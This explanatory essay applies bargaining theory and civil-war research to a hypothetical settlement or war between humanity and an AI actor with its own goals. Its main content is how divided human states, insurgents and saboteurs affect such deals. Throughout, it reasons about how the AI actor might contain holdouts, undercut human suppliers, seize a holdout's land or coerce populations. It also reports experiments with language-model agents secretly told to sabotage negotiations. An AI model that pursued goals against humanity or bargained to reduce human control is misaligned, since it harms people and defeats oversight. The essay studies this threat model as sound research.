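# Divided humanity and resistance factions in bargaining between humans and AI actors

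## Bargaining between humans and AI, and the assumption that each side is one actor

Advanced AI systems may one day have goals that conflict with human goals and enough power to fight for them. Some researchers use bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies how parties divide something they each want, to examine whether such a conflict would end in war or in a deal. Their models usually have two players, humanity and the AI.

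In practice, humans would not act as one side. Suppose an AI actor, meaning an AI system or a coordinated group of them with its own goals and the power to bargain or fight, offers terms. Humans would keep a fixed share of the world's land and energy, the AI actor would take the rest, and neither would attack the other. Most governments accept, but a few refuse, including one with nuclear weapons. An armed movement keeps fighting inside one country that accepted, and in another an engineer acting alone cuts the power to a data centre. The agreement may then be worthless, because nobody on the human side can make everyone keep it. The attacks may also lead the AI actor to coerce or kill populations that it would otherwise have left alone.

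### Why a costly war leaves room for a deal

The standard model comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which tries to explain why wars keep happening even though they are costly. Two states, A and B, dispute a territory, and x is the proportion of it that A controls, from 0 to 1. If they fight, A wins the whole territory with probability p, and otherwise B wins it. Fighting has a cost of c<sub>A</sub> for A and c<sub>B</sub> for B. If both states are risk-neutral, war is worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B. A therefore prefers peace when x is above p − c<sub>A</sub>, and B prefers it when x is below p + c<sub>B</sub>. Because both costs are positive, there is always a range of divisions between these two values that both states prefer to war, called the bargaining range.

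In Fearon's example, two people can agree on how to split $100, or they can fight, in which case each pays $20 for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both are better off with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

The result needs three assumptions, none of which Fearon thought very strong. There must be some true probability of victory, even if the parties estimate it differently. The parties must not prefer risking everything to taking a sure share. And the thing in dispute must be divisible, which side payments and links to other issues can usually make possible. The result also assumes that each party is a unitary actor, meaning that the model treats it as one decision-maker, able to accept a deal and make all its members keep it. Fearon notes in his first footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate,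 though cumbersome, name for his subject. He left out wars in which leaders take the gains while citizens bear the costs, although he considered them very important in practice.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses a variant that is easier to apply to AI. War destroys a fraction d of whatever the parties are fighting over, so if one side would win with probability p, war is worth p(1 − d) to that side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the other. Suppose the AI side would win with probability 0.7 and war would destroy 20% of the resources. War is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the AI side and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to humanity, and peace would save the remaining 0.20. Both sides do better than war if humanity gets a share between 0.24 and 0.44, because the AI side then keeps more than 0.56.

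### Humanity and AI as the two parties

Goldstein (2025), a philosopher, applied this model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He accepts that a bargaining range normally exists but argues that humans and AI systems would be unusually bad at reaching a deal inside it. One reason is information failure, in which the parties disagree about who would win. AI capabilities are hard to measure, there has been no AI–human war to learn from, and many people may doubt that an AI system could be a serious opponent. In the example above, suppose the AI side puts its chance of victory at 0.7 and humanity puts its own at 0.6. The AI side will then accept no less than 0.56, and humanity no less than 0.48. These minimums add up to 1.04, which is more than the total of 1, so no division satisfies both.

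The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one cannot trust the other to keep it later. Goldstein's main case is a shift in power. If the AI side's chance of victory later rises from 0.7 to 0.95, war will be worth only 0.04 to humanity, and the AI side can cut the human share almost to that level without provoking a fight. Humans who foresee this have a motive to fight early. He adds that the two sides would lack shared markers for limiting a war, since AI systems may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return for the AI side sparing theirs.

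Goldstein limits the argument to AI of roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems pose little risk, and he compares much stronger ones to people stepping on anthills, where the stronger party loses almost nothing in a conflict. For example, if the AI side had a 99% chance of winning and war would destroy only 1% of the resources, a bargaining range would still exist, but the human share would be only about 1% to 2%.

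He also considers the objection that AI systems have no government and so could not wage a war together. He replies that they might form one by pooling money, voting online and setting up their own police forces, or might fight without one, as guerrillas do in civil wars. He means his analysis to cover anything from a single superintelligent agent to a swarm of copies or a union of different systems. He does not raise the same objection about the human side, although humanity has no single government either.

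He explicitly sets aside competition among special interests within a state. He says such causes of war have less to do with the features of the party under attack, and that little can be said now about the motives of particular future leaders or interest groups. These are fair reasons not to predict which human faction would start a war, but weaker reasons to ignore factions when asking whether a peace would last. We can expect that some movement will reject the terms without knowing the motives of any particular one.

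More recent models keep the same two players. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) sets an artificial general intelligence against "the human authorities", who either trust it or try to shut it down. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats the human population as one party for most of the analysis. He examines how good a peaceful deal would be. Bargaining guarantees a party only what it would get if talks failed, and for humans that may be less than they had before AI existed. An AI that does not care about humans leaves them as well off as before only while they have leverage, either because it needs what they supply or because they can impose losses that are large relative to what it can produce.

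### What happens when one side is divided

Economists who study war know that treating each side as a single actor is a simplification. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024) lists this among the assumptions of its survey and describes models that drop it. In some of these models, a leader who takes most of the spoils while the population bears the losses is more willing to fight than the population would be.

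Powell showed that a split inside one party can cause a war that a united party would have avoided. In his model, that party has a faction in power and a rival faction out of power. Whichever faction is out of power gets a share λ of what the party holds, and the rulers get the rest. The present rulers keep power with probability r if they settle and r′ if they fight and win. If they lose, both factions get nothing.

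Let humanity be that party, with the same 0.3 chance of victory and 20% destruction as before, and suppose for illustration that λ = 0.1, r = 0.4 and r′ = 0.9. If the rulers settle, they can expect 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42 of the human share. If they fight and win, they can expect 0.82 of what is left. Even if the AI side concedes 0.44, the most it would accept, peace is worth 0.185 to the rulers and war is worth 0.24 × 0.82, or 0.197, so they fight. The rival faction would get 0.255 from that peace and only 0.043 from war, so it would gain more than enough to compensate the rulers for settling. But once it held power it would have no reason to compensate them, and the rulers know this. The effect depends on r′ being larger than r, so rulers who do not expect a settlement to weaken their hold on power have no such motive to fight.

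Models of this kind still give each side a leader who decides whether it fights. Humanity has no such leader, and even a world assembly might not fill the role, because a group of rational members can have inconsistent preferences. Suppose the assembly had three equal blocs. The first wants to accept the AI actor's terms, would next prefer to hold out for better ones, and likes war least. The second wants to hold out, and would rather fight than accept the present terms. The third wants to fight at once, before the AI side grows stronger, and for the same reason would rather accept now than delay. Two of the three blocs prefer accepting to holding out, two prefer holding out to fighting, and two prefer fighting to accepting. The majority's preferences are therefore circular even though each bloc's are consistent, and the answer an AI actor got when it asked what humanity wanted would depend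 on the order of the votes. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026), which is about the goals developers should give AI systems, draws the related conclusion from wars and trade disputes that humanity is not a coherent agent with one utility function.

### Who signs, who enforces and who gets the blame

In the two-player model "humanity accepts 0.35" is a single event. Among real humans it breaks up into several.

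An agreement binds only the territory and forces that its signatory commands. The choice of signatory also affects the terms. When Mohseni divides the human side into groups, he finds that if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without an agreement, however badly the AI needs the input. A group has leverage if it controls a chokepoint, such as a supply of chips that no one else can provide, or if it joins other suppliers in a coalition. In one of his computed examples, a small group with this leverage stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent of humans, while everyone else comes to rely on the AI's goodwill much earlier. Division can therefore leave humans much worse off even if every signatory keeps its word.

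A government may sign an agreement in good faith and still fail to stop attacks from its own soil. Such attacks reduce the value of peace but don't necessarily eliminate it. If people outside the agreement destroy 5% of the resources, peace saves 0.15 instead of 0.20. In the example, the AI side still needs 0.56 and humanity still needs 0.24, but they now have 0.95 to divide, so the human share can be anywhere between 0.24 and 0.39. This range disappears only when the continuing attacks destroy as much as the war would have. The unitary model is less forgiving, because any attack counts as humanity breaking its promise.

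The forgiving result depends on the AI actor knowing who attacked. A data centre bomber might be a lone engineer, a state that never signed the agreement, or a signatory cheating through a proxy. If the AI actor cannot tell these apart, it may punish a government that kept the agreement, and a government that expects punishment whatever it does has less reason to comply. Humans would face the same problem if Goldstein's loosely coordinated AI guerrillas broke a truce that other AI systems meant to keep.

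### Four kinds of human actor

The effect a person or group can have on a settlement depends largely on what they control. A collaborating government accepts the settlement and helps to enforce it; the term carries no moral judgement here. It has police, courts and an army, and it may run power stations or factories that the AI actor needs. It can block enforcement on its territory by ceasing to cooperate. Because the AI actor has come to rely on it, a change in its policy could do more harm than years of scattered attacks.

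Holdout states, which refuse to join an agreement, can keep inspectors out and shelter people who carry out attacks elsewhere. A holdout that controls a chokepoint can also withhold access to it. A large nuclear power might even be a veto player, a party that can keep a war going by itself, so that there is no full peace without its consent. A small state with few weapons would change very little by refusing, however firmly it did so.

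Insurgents are organised armed groups that do not control a state. They cannot commit or withhold a country's resources, but they can take districts out of a government's control, so that it cannot carry out an agreement there, and they can make agreements harder to enforce. They have commanders with whom the other parties can negotiate. Researchers on civil wars call such a group a spoiler if it uses violence to undermine a settlement it sees as a threat.

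Saboteurs acting alone or in very small cells cannot veto a deal, because it does not require their consent. Nobody could obtain consent from all of them anyway, since each decides separately and an agreement with one does not bind the others. The harm they can do depends on their access and their weapons. Goldstein points out that biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on AI systems, in which case saboteurs would be more likely to target machines, cables and power supplies. He also notes that data centres may be inside human cities, where an attack on the machines, or a reprisal for one, would endanger bystanders.

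### Enforceability and the AI actor's response

Whether a settlement can be enforced is a separate question from how an AI actor would respond to resistance. An agreement might collapse with few deaths if the AI actor moved its machines out of reach and ignored the people attacking them. Another might hold for decades because the AI actor, or a government working for it, punished civilians so harshly that attacks stopped. Enforceability depends on how reliable human promises are, while the AI actor's response depends on what it would gain by using force. That gain may be very small if, as the commentator Matthew Barnett has argued, an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them.

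A second model of Powell's shows how resistance could alter that calculation. Unlike most bargaining models, it includes the resources spent on staying armed as well as those destroyed by fighting. If the parties are very patient, at least one of them prefers war whenever war would destroy a smaller fraction of resources than the two sides spend on arms in each period of peace. If d is 0.2, this happens when arms take more than a fifth of all resources. President Eisenhower had a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

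Sabotage would, in the same way, force an AI actor to use more resources to guard itself. But war is worthwhile in Powell's model because victory eliminates the opponent and therefore the need to guard against it. Defeating a government would not eliminate saboteurs who never obeyed it. An AI actor that reasoned as Powell's states do would gain less from attacking that government than the model implies, and it might turn its attention to the population the saboteurs live among.

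## Human states and groups that refuse a settlement, and deals made without them

In the earlier example, the AI side will concede at most 0.44 to avoid a war, and a united humanity would accept anything above 0.24. Suppose instead that humanity consists of four groups, that any one of them can start the war alone, and that each demands at least 0.12. The AI side would rather fight than concede the total of 0.48, so no deal can include everyone, even though war would destroy a fifth of what they are dividing.

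More generally, let r<sub>i</sub> be the least that group i will accept. A deal that includes every group is possible only if these minimums add up to 0.44 or less. If each group's minimum is 0.12, two groups leave 0.20 to spare and three leave 0.08, but four would need 0.48, which is over the limit.

### Why the demands can add up to too much

This result depends on what each of the four groups expects from a war, as well as on the split itself. If the groups agreed about how a war would go, and each expected to keep a quarter of the 0.24 that humans would have left on average, each would settle for 0.06 and the bargaining range would be as wide as before. A minimum of 0.12 means that each group expects to keep half of what humans have left. They cannot all be right about the same war, but each may be overconfident. Each may also expect to do well in a war that it starts when it chooses,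 while other humans suffer most of the damage.

The political scientist David Cunningham argues in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (Cunningham 2006) that additional veto players make bargaining harder because fewer agreements are acceptable to everyone, the parties know less about one another, and they have more reason to hold out and more chances to change allies.

Each veto player adds its own conditions, and a treaty must meet all of them, so adding veto players can shrink the set of acceptable treaties but never expand it. This matters most when the parties disagree about several things at once. For example, one government might let an AI actor run power grids but not weapons, while another might care mainly about who owns farmland.

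Governments and publics already disagree about AI. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of US adults gave that answer and 8% said development was too slow. The 32-country Ipsos survey *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. A US executive order of June 2026 called only for a voluntary framework that would give the government early access to top models, though an analysis in Lawfare that October described the result as a licensing system in practice. These positions concern AI policy, so we can't infer from them who would refuse terms from an AI actor. But a government that insisted on permanent human control would have to reject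 almost any settlement that gave an AI actor authority of its own, even if governments without that principle could consider one.

When the AI side does not know the minimum each group would accept, its offers are less likely to win over every group as the number of groups grows. Suppose each group independently accepts its offer with probability 0.9. All four groups then accept with probability 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.66. With ten groups, the probability falls to about 0.35. The AI side could make more generous offers, but it would have to give more to every group to win over the one or two that would have refused.

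Holding out can benefit a group even when nobody is overconfident. Suppose each group's true minimum is 0.06 and three groups have signed for that amount, or 0.18 in total. The AI side would still rather give the last group up to 0.26 than go to war. Every group would therefore like to sign last, and each has a reason to claim that it needs 0.12 when it would accept 0.06.

### Leaving the holdout outside

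The AI side does not need every group to agree. It can reach a partial settlement, which only some of the warring parties sign. Suppose three groups accept 0.12 each, 0.36 in total, and the AI side uses 0.03 to contain the fourth, for instance by guarding its own sites and intercepting attacks. The AI side keeps 0.61, more than the 0.56 it expects from war.

In this calculation, the fourth group gets nothing. If the group instead keeps resources worth y that the AI side would otherwise have used, the AI side prefers the partial settlement to war as long as y plus its loss from containing the group is less than 0.08. If that loss is 0.03, the AI side can let the group keep any amount less than 0.05.

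Containment might fail. Suppose that with probability q the fourth group starts the general war anyway, after the AI side has spent its 0.03. If the holdout keeps nothing, the AI side gets 0.61 when containment works and 0.53 when it fails. On average this is better than fighting at once unless q is above about 0.62, so the AI side can accept a fairly unreliable peace. This assumes that a later war would go no worse for the AI side than an immediate one. If the holdout was building weapons in the meantime, the AI side would have the usual motive to attack early.

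Whether a group is a veto player thus depends on how much the other parties would lose by doing without it. In this example, a nuclear-armed state that could destroy a tenth of the resources despite every precaution has a veto, because 0.10 is more than the 0.08 available. A state that the AI side can contain at a loss of 0.03 has no veto, even if its leaders say they will never accept the terms.

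The AI side can also have reason to exclude a group that would have signed, if containing the group takes less than the share it would accept. If each of the four would accept 0.10, a full deal is possible and leaves the AI side with 0.60. But if the AI side signs with three of them and uses 0.03 to contain the fourth, it keeps 0.67. So some groups may be outside a partial settlement because the AI side never made them an acceptable offer.

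### What happened in civil wars

Civil wars provide the best available evidence on these questions, because a government often faces several rebel groups that bargain separately. In *Testing the effect of veto players on duration* (2011), Cunningham counts an actor as a veto player if it has its own preferences about the outcome, a cohesive organisation and enough military capacity to continue the war alone, so a small band that depends on a larger ally would not count.

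Cunningham's 2006 study applied a logit model, a standard method for estimating the probability of an event, to monthly data on the parties to civil wars since the Second World War. He found that wars with more veto players tended to last longer. His book *Barriers to Peace in Civil War* extended the work to over 200 civil wars. *The effects of veto players on conflict severity* (Cunningham 2011) reports from the book's results that a war with four veto players was nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. Wars with more veto players also had more casualties and shorter periods of peace afterwards.

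Cunningham contrasts Rwanda with neighbouring Burundi. Rwanda's war had two combatants, who began talks early, used the fighting to judge how much each would have to concede, and signed an agreement that could have ended the conflict. In Burundi, the war went on for years before negotiations began, and it took another decade for all the significant rebel groups to leave the conflict. Having few veto players made an agreement easier to sign in Rwanda but did not ensure that it would last, and extremists carried out a genocide there after it was signed.

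The correlation between veto players and long wars could partly run the other way, because a long war gives rebel movements more time to split. Monthly data help because they record who was fighting at each point, not just how many groups appeared over the whole war. But they can't rule out a third cause, such as a weak government that lets many groups form and can't defeat any of them. Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham studied how wars start in *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (2013). She collected annual data on the internal structure of self-determination movements and found that divided movements were much more likely to end up in civil war.

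The condition about military capacity is the hardest to carry over to AI. Some rebel groups with a few thousand fighters in mountainous terrain can outlast a poor government. The same groups might have no way to threaten an AI actor whose machines are well protected. As an AI actor's power grew, fewer human groups could block a settlement, perhaps only a few nuclear states and the countries that control supplies it needs. That would make a deal easier to reach, but it would also mean the AI side did not have to offer humans much.

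Cunningham studied how long it takes for a whole war to end. A partial settlement is meant only to stop the fighting between the parties that sign it. Mediators have often doubted that this is possible, because attacks by parties outside the deal might draw the signatories back into war. Nilsson (2008) was the first to test this claim statistically, in *Partial Peace*.

She argues that the people who sign a partial agreement know who is missing and can guess that those groups will keep fighting. Because they took that violence into account when they signed, it should not change their minds. In the example above, the AI side makes the same calculation when it counts 0.03 for containment against the deal.

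Her data cover 82 peace agreements in 40 internal armed conflicts between 1989 and 2004. She counted peace between a government and a rebel group as broken if fighting between them killed at least 25 people in a year, starting the year after the agreement. She measured each pair separately because a government can be at peace with one group while fighting others. In Colombia, the government made peace with the EPL in 1991, and by this measure the peace lasted until 2004, although two other rebel groups, FARC and the ELN, never stopped fighting.

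Nilsson used a Cox model, which compares the risk that peace will break down in different circumstances, and controlled for factors including the intensity of the war and the presence of peacekeepers. When an agreement in a conflict with several rebel groups left out at least one of them, the risk of renewed violence involving any party was 84% higher. Groups that had not signed were twice as likely to be fighting as groups that had. But the risk among signatories was 0.75 times what it was under an agreement that included everyone, which was not a statistically significant difference. The difference was also not significant in years when an excluded group was fighting, with a ratio of 1.05. She estimated that peace lasted about eight years for a group that signed an agreement and two for one that did not.

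These results show that a partial peace can last. They are weaker evidence that leaving groups out does no harm to the signatories, because peace between signatories broke down in only about 30 cases and the estimates are imprecise. Nilsson's test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.7 around the ratio of 1.05. Fighting by outsiders might therefore more than double the risk that peace between the signatories breaks down without the study detecting it.

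Nilsson's argument also implies a selection problem. If parties look ahead, they will sign a partial agreement only when they think they can live with the groups outside it. Cases in which a holdout was too dangerous would never have produced an agreement, so they are missing from the data. Nilsson acknowledges that she could not compare partial agreements with no agreement at all. Her findings support the view that parties are fairly good at recognising when a partial peace will work, at least when they know the excluded groups well from years of fighting them. An AI actor would not have that experience of human holdouts.

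### AI negotiators facing a covert blocker

Recent experiments test whether AI systems can reach a deal without a party that does not want one. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play all the parties in a negotiation. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapted the setting from a classroom exercise. Six parties negotiate over a project such as an airport. Each has secret scores for the possible terms and a minimum total that it will accept. A deal must satisfy at least five parties, including the company proposing the project and the body funding it.

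When all six parties were GPT-4 agents instructed to compromise, 81% of games ended in a successful deal. With one agent trying to sabotage the talks, the rate fell to 63%, or to 58% if the researchers told the saboteur whom to isolate. When the proposer was a greedy agent, which sought a deal but pushed for the best possible terms, only 27% of games succeeded. The researchers ran each version only 20 times and GPT-4 is long out of date, but the pattern fits the theory of veto players, because the greedy agent, whose consent was essential, did more harm than a saboteur whose consent was unnecessary.

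*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a repeated game called TASMAN. Five parties, including a drone company, a transport department and an aviation safety body, negotiate over five issues with four options each. They have up to 15 rounds, and a deal passes with four of the five votes. One party secretly wants every negotiation to fail but has to give plausible reasons for its votes. In each game, between seven and ten of the 1,024 possible deals were acceptable to all four honest parties, so they could pass any of these without the blocker's vote.

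The same parties played 20 games in a row. In some versions, each agent gave the others trust scores after every game and saw those scores in the next one. By the fifth game in the main setting, honest agents gave the blocker the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and the scoring method. Yet the scores did not lead to significantly more deals. When agents had no instructions on how to use the scores, between 47% and 64.5% of games ended without an agreement.

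The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a deal. The ranges cover three methods of calculating trust. "Hard bargainers" are honest agents instructed to hold out for good terms.

| Model and setting | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hard bargainers | 47.0 | 47.0–53.0 | 45.0–50.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one hard bargainer | 36.5 | 43.0–48.5 | 42.5–52.5 |
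| Grok 4.1 Fast, two hard bargainers | 41.5 | 41.0–46.5 | 50.5–53.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, one hard bargainer | 45.5 | 35.5–45.0 | 58.0–68.5 |

Most failures were near misses, in which one hard bargainer joined the blocker in voting against a deal that every honest party could have accepted. With two hard bargainers and trust scores, this happened in around 90% of Gemini's failed games and up to 48% of Grok's. The voting rule allows one refusal, so if the blocker always refuses, all four honest parties have to agree and each of them has a veto. The hard bargainers usually knew who the blocker was, but they noticed in only 0.8% of these cases that their vote had become decisive. Many of them thought it was too early to settle and waited for a better offer.

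Guidance on what the trust scores meant and how to use them when proposing and voting helped Grok a good deal. To check whether the agents were simply forming better judgements, Sarker and colleagues gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided ones had produced. In the setting with one hard bargainer, this raised the share of successful games by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points. Guidance with uninformative scores did not significantly improve on having no scores. Gemini identified the blocker more accurately than Grok but gained much less from the guidance, because its hard bargainers mostly ignored their trust scores when casting the deciding vote.

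Not all AI negotiators fail this way. Two other reasoning models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini, reached agreement in more than 94% of games without trust scores. The researchers concentrated on Gemini and Grok partly because the other two had little room to improve. More capable systems may have no trouble with the game.

The game also makes exclusion easier than it would be in a war. Once four parties have voted for a deal, the blocker can do nothing more about it, so containing the blocker needs no resources. A state that lost such a vote would still have its army. In a war, as in the game, a holdout can give the remaining parties more bargaining power. After the fourth group in the earlier example refuses, the AI side has only 0.05 to spare. If any of the other three then raises its demand by more than that, the AI side must either do without that group too or go to war.

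### When human groups compete to supply the AI

In the cases so far, each group could demand concessions because the AI side needed its consent. An AI actor might instead need something that many groups could provide, such as electricity, chips or skilled labour. Division among humans then has the opposite effect and leads them to ask for too little.

Mohseni's result about identical suppliers undercutting one another comes from a simple auction. Each group names the payoff it requires, and the AI, which does not care about human welfare, buys from the group that asks for the least. The others get their no-deal payoff. Suppose the no-deal payoff is 0.06 and the lowest request is 0.10. A group that is about to lose can ask for 0.09, win the contract and be better off. Another can then ask for 0.08, and so on until the lowest request reaches 0.06, where nobody gains by going lower.

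If the groups differ only in their no-deal payoffs, the winner gets at most the second-lowest of those payoffs. For example, if the no-deal payoffs are 0.04, 0.06 and 0.09, the winner gets at most 0.06.

The proof assumes that one group can supply everything the AI needs. If each could provide only a third of the electricity, the AI would have to buy from several, and the last one it needed could ask for more. The proof also assumes that the groups do not cooperate. A coalition of suppliers would avoid the problem but would be hard to hold together, because any member could gain by leaving and selling at a slightly lower price. The coalition would need some way to punish members that left, which is a smaller version of the enforcement problem that humanity as a whole faces.

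In Mohseni's example, a small group that makes up 5% of the population controls a chokepoint. Even if the AI gives no weight to human welfare, this group is better off than before AI until the AI can produce 92% as much without human help as with it. But when the AI can produce half as much without humans, the rest of the population is as well off as before only if the AI gives human welfare a weight of at least 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less than half the small group's bargaining power and would lose 80% of its former welfare if talks failed, compared with 20% for the small group. If the majority had the same bargaining power and potential loss as the small group, it would be at least as well off as before at the 50% level even if the AI gave human welfare no weight. The example therefore illustrates only how unequal the outcome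 could be.

An AI actor that understood both effects would try to avoid depending on any one group. It could pay for a second chip factory in another country, or spread its data centres over several power grids. A state that once had a veto because of what it supplied would then have to compete with other suppliers. Human governments might foresee this and refuse to help build the alternatives, but each would be tempted by the payment for helping.

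### The Nez Perce treaty of 1863

A stronger party can also make a deal with one group for something that belongs to another. The United States did this to the Nez Perce, a people of the inland Northwest. An 1855 treaty reserved about 7.5 million acres for them. Prospectors found gold there in 1860, and in 1863 US commissioners negotiated a new treaty that cut the reservation to about a tenth of its size. The leaders who signed, most of them followers of a chief known as Lawyer, generally lived inside the new boundaries and kept their homes. Several leaders whose land lay outside, including Old Joseph of the Wallowa Valley, refused to sign, but the government treated the treaty as binding on all Nez Perce.

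In *An Indian's View of Indian Affairs* (1879), Old Joseph's son, Chief Joseph, compared this to a man paying a neighbour for Joseph's horses after Joseph had refused to sell them.

For fourteen years the bands that had not signed mostly stayed where they were. President Grant set aside part of the Wallowa Valley for Joseph's band in 1873, but he reversed the order two years later as settlers pressed for the land. In May 1877 General Oliver Howard gave the bands thirty days to move to the reservation. They were preparing to go when a few young men killed several settlers in revenge for earlier killings, and the army attacked. It also attacked the camp of Looking Glass, a leader who had been trying to stay out of the war, which drove his people to join it. Around 750 men, women and children fled more than 1,100 miles towards Canada. Most of the survivors surrendered in October, about forty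 miles from the border, and the government kept them in Kansas and then in what is now Oklahoma until 1885.

The United States and the Nez Perce who had signed the treaty of 1863 remained at peace throughout. Most of these Nez Perce stayed out of the war, and some served the army as scouts. On Nilsson's measure of peace between signatories, the treaty would count as a success. The war was with people who had never agreed to the treaty, and it began when the government tried to enforce the treaty against them.

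In a partial settlement with an AI actor, the signatory governments might give up only their own land and energy. A holdout state would then lose nothing by staying outside, and the AI actor would need to guard only against attacks. Alternatively, the settlement might assign the AI actor a mine, a river or a stretch of desert that belonged to the holdout, which would let the signatories give up less of their own. In the example, the AI actor could leave the fourth group with up to 0.05 and still prefer the deal to war. But it would gain by taking that 0.05 as well, unless the extra resources needed to contain the group exceeded the value of the land.

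## How violent minorities break agreements that others have signed

In Nilsson's data, fighting by groups outside an agreement had no clear effect on peace between its signatories. Yet small groups have sometimes wrecked agreements that larger ones had made, as extremists did in Rwanda. In August 1993, the government and a rebel force of mostly Tutsi exiles signed the Arusha Accords to end a war that had killed about 10,000 people. The accords gave no role to the CDR, an extremist Hutu party. The genocide that began the following spring killed more than 800,000 people in less than three months.

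### Types of spoiler and how to respond to them

Much of the research on such groups starts from Stedman's *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (2000), a version of an article he published in 1997. Stedman, a political scientist, applies the term "spoiler" to individual leaders as well as groups, whether they are protecting their own position or object to the peace on principle. In his account, spoilers exist only after at least two warring parties have publicly committed to peace.

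Spoilers can be inside or outside an agreement. An inside spoiler has signed but fails to carry out its main obligations. It usually hides this because it wants the process to continue while it gains strength from it. An outside spoiler has refused to sign or been excluded by the signatories. It tends to use open violence, such as murdering moderates or carrying out massacres when talks make progress.

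Stedman also classifies spoilers by their aims. Limited spoilers want something specific, such as a share of power or safety for their followers, though they may sacrifice a great deal to get it. Total spoilers want all the power, and no offer or threat will change their minds. Greedy spoilers adjust their aims to the risks, and demand more when the risks are low.

Stedman recommends a different response to each type of spoiler. For limited spoilers he suggests inducement, which means meeting their demands if the other parties can accept them. Greedy spoilers would respond to concessions by asking for more, so he suggests socialisation, in which the body overseeing the peace sets rules of acceptable behaviour, argues for them, and rewards or punishes the spoiler accordingly. Total spoilers require coercion, but if nobody is willing to defeat them by force, he favours what he calls the departing-train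 strategy, in which the peace process goes ahead without the spoiler while peacekeepers protect the parties that signed.

He compared five cases from the 1990s, all overseen mainly by the United Nations, and counted a response as successful if it left the spoiler weaker relative to its opponents.

| Spoiler | Type | Main response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RENAMO, rebels in Mozambique | Limited | Inducement and socialisation | Success |
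| Khmer Rouge, Cambodia | Total | Departing train | Success |
| State of Cambodia, the existing government | Greedy | Inducement | Failure |
| UNITA, rebels in Angola | Greedy | Inducement | Failure |
| CDR, Rwanda | Total | Threat to withdraw peacekeepers | Failure |

These results fit Stedman's recommendations, but five cases are too few to test them, and he called his findings provisional. None of the five involved an attempt to defeat a spoiler by force.

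The Rwandan case shows how a response to one spoiler can help another. President Habyarimana had signed the accords but was delaying the new government they required, so the UN threatened to pull out its peacekeepers unless he complied. The threat put pressure on him but also encouraged the CDR, which opposed the whole agreement. In January 1994 an informant had already warned the UN commander of a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers to drive the force out. Stedman's 1997 article concludes that threatening to withdraw can work only if, among other things, every party wants the settlement to succeed. An AI actor that responded to an attack by cutting off services to a whole country would run a similar risk, because it would harm the people who were keeping the agreement and please those who wanted nothing to do with AI.

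Stedman attributes the difference between success and failure mainly to these outside overseers. A settlement between humans and an AI actor might not have one, because it is hard to see who would be independent of both sides and strong enough to enforce the terms. Without one, the AI actor would have to decide what kind of spoiler it faced while it was itself under attack.

### Ending an agreement or changing it

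Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major criticised Stedman's typology in *The Perils of Profiling* (2006). According to *Identifying Spoiling Behavior and Spoiler Management Strategies*, a student paper from E-International Relations, they argue that a group attacks an agreement when it thinks it can improve its position by acting alone, and that its demands grow with what it thinks it can get. Any group might therefore become greedy given the opportunity, and mediators should pay more attention to the balance of power than to leaders' character. *Spoiling the Peace or Seeking the Spoils?* (Findley 2007) also traces the incentive to spoil to capability and opportunity, which change as a peace process moves from negotiation to implementation.

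It is often hard to tell which account is right. In Angola, government troops killed UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, in February 2002, and UNITA signed a ceasefire about six weeks later. This fits Stedman's view that a party can change type when its leader changes. But UNITA was also close to military defeat, so it had little to gain from fighting on under any leader.

If Greenhill and Major are right, an AI actor that grew stronger would face fewer spoilers among states and armies, because fewer of them could hope to gain by attacking. Stedman's total spoilers would be less affected, because they pay little attention to their chances of success.

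Spoilers may use violence either to end an agreement or to change its terms or how the parties carry them out. Andrew Reiter's *Fighting over Peace* (2016), which uses data on 300 civil war agreements signed since the beginning of the 1990s, finds that the two aims are equally common. According to Nascimento's review, *Peace Processes and the Role of Spoilers* (2018), the book concludes that spoiling is mainly a bargaining tool and seriously threatens agreements only in specific circumstances.

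The earlier example with four human groups shows how violence can work as a bargaining tool. The AI side left out the fourth group because containing it took only 0.03, while including it would have meant giving it 0.10. By attacking, the fourth group can raise what containment takes above 0.10, so that the AI side does better by offering the group the 0.10 it wanted from the start. But the other three groups may then conclude that they could also get more by attacking.

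Reiter finds that this kind of violence works best for powerful groups that negotiators did not consult enough, and that changing an agreement in response usually leads to a stronger peace. This may partly be a selection effect, because parties are more likely to revise an agreement they already want to save. In some cases the groups' demands were impossible to meet and were a sign that the peace was about to fail. Newman and Richmond (2006) argue in *Peace Building and Spoilers* that imposed or badly designed peace processes can encourage spoiling, which would be a concern if an AI actor dictated its terms.

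### How one attack reduces trust

A group too weak to win a war may still be able to end an agreement by convincing one signatory that the other can't be trusted. Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter modelled this in *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002) and restated the argument in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006).

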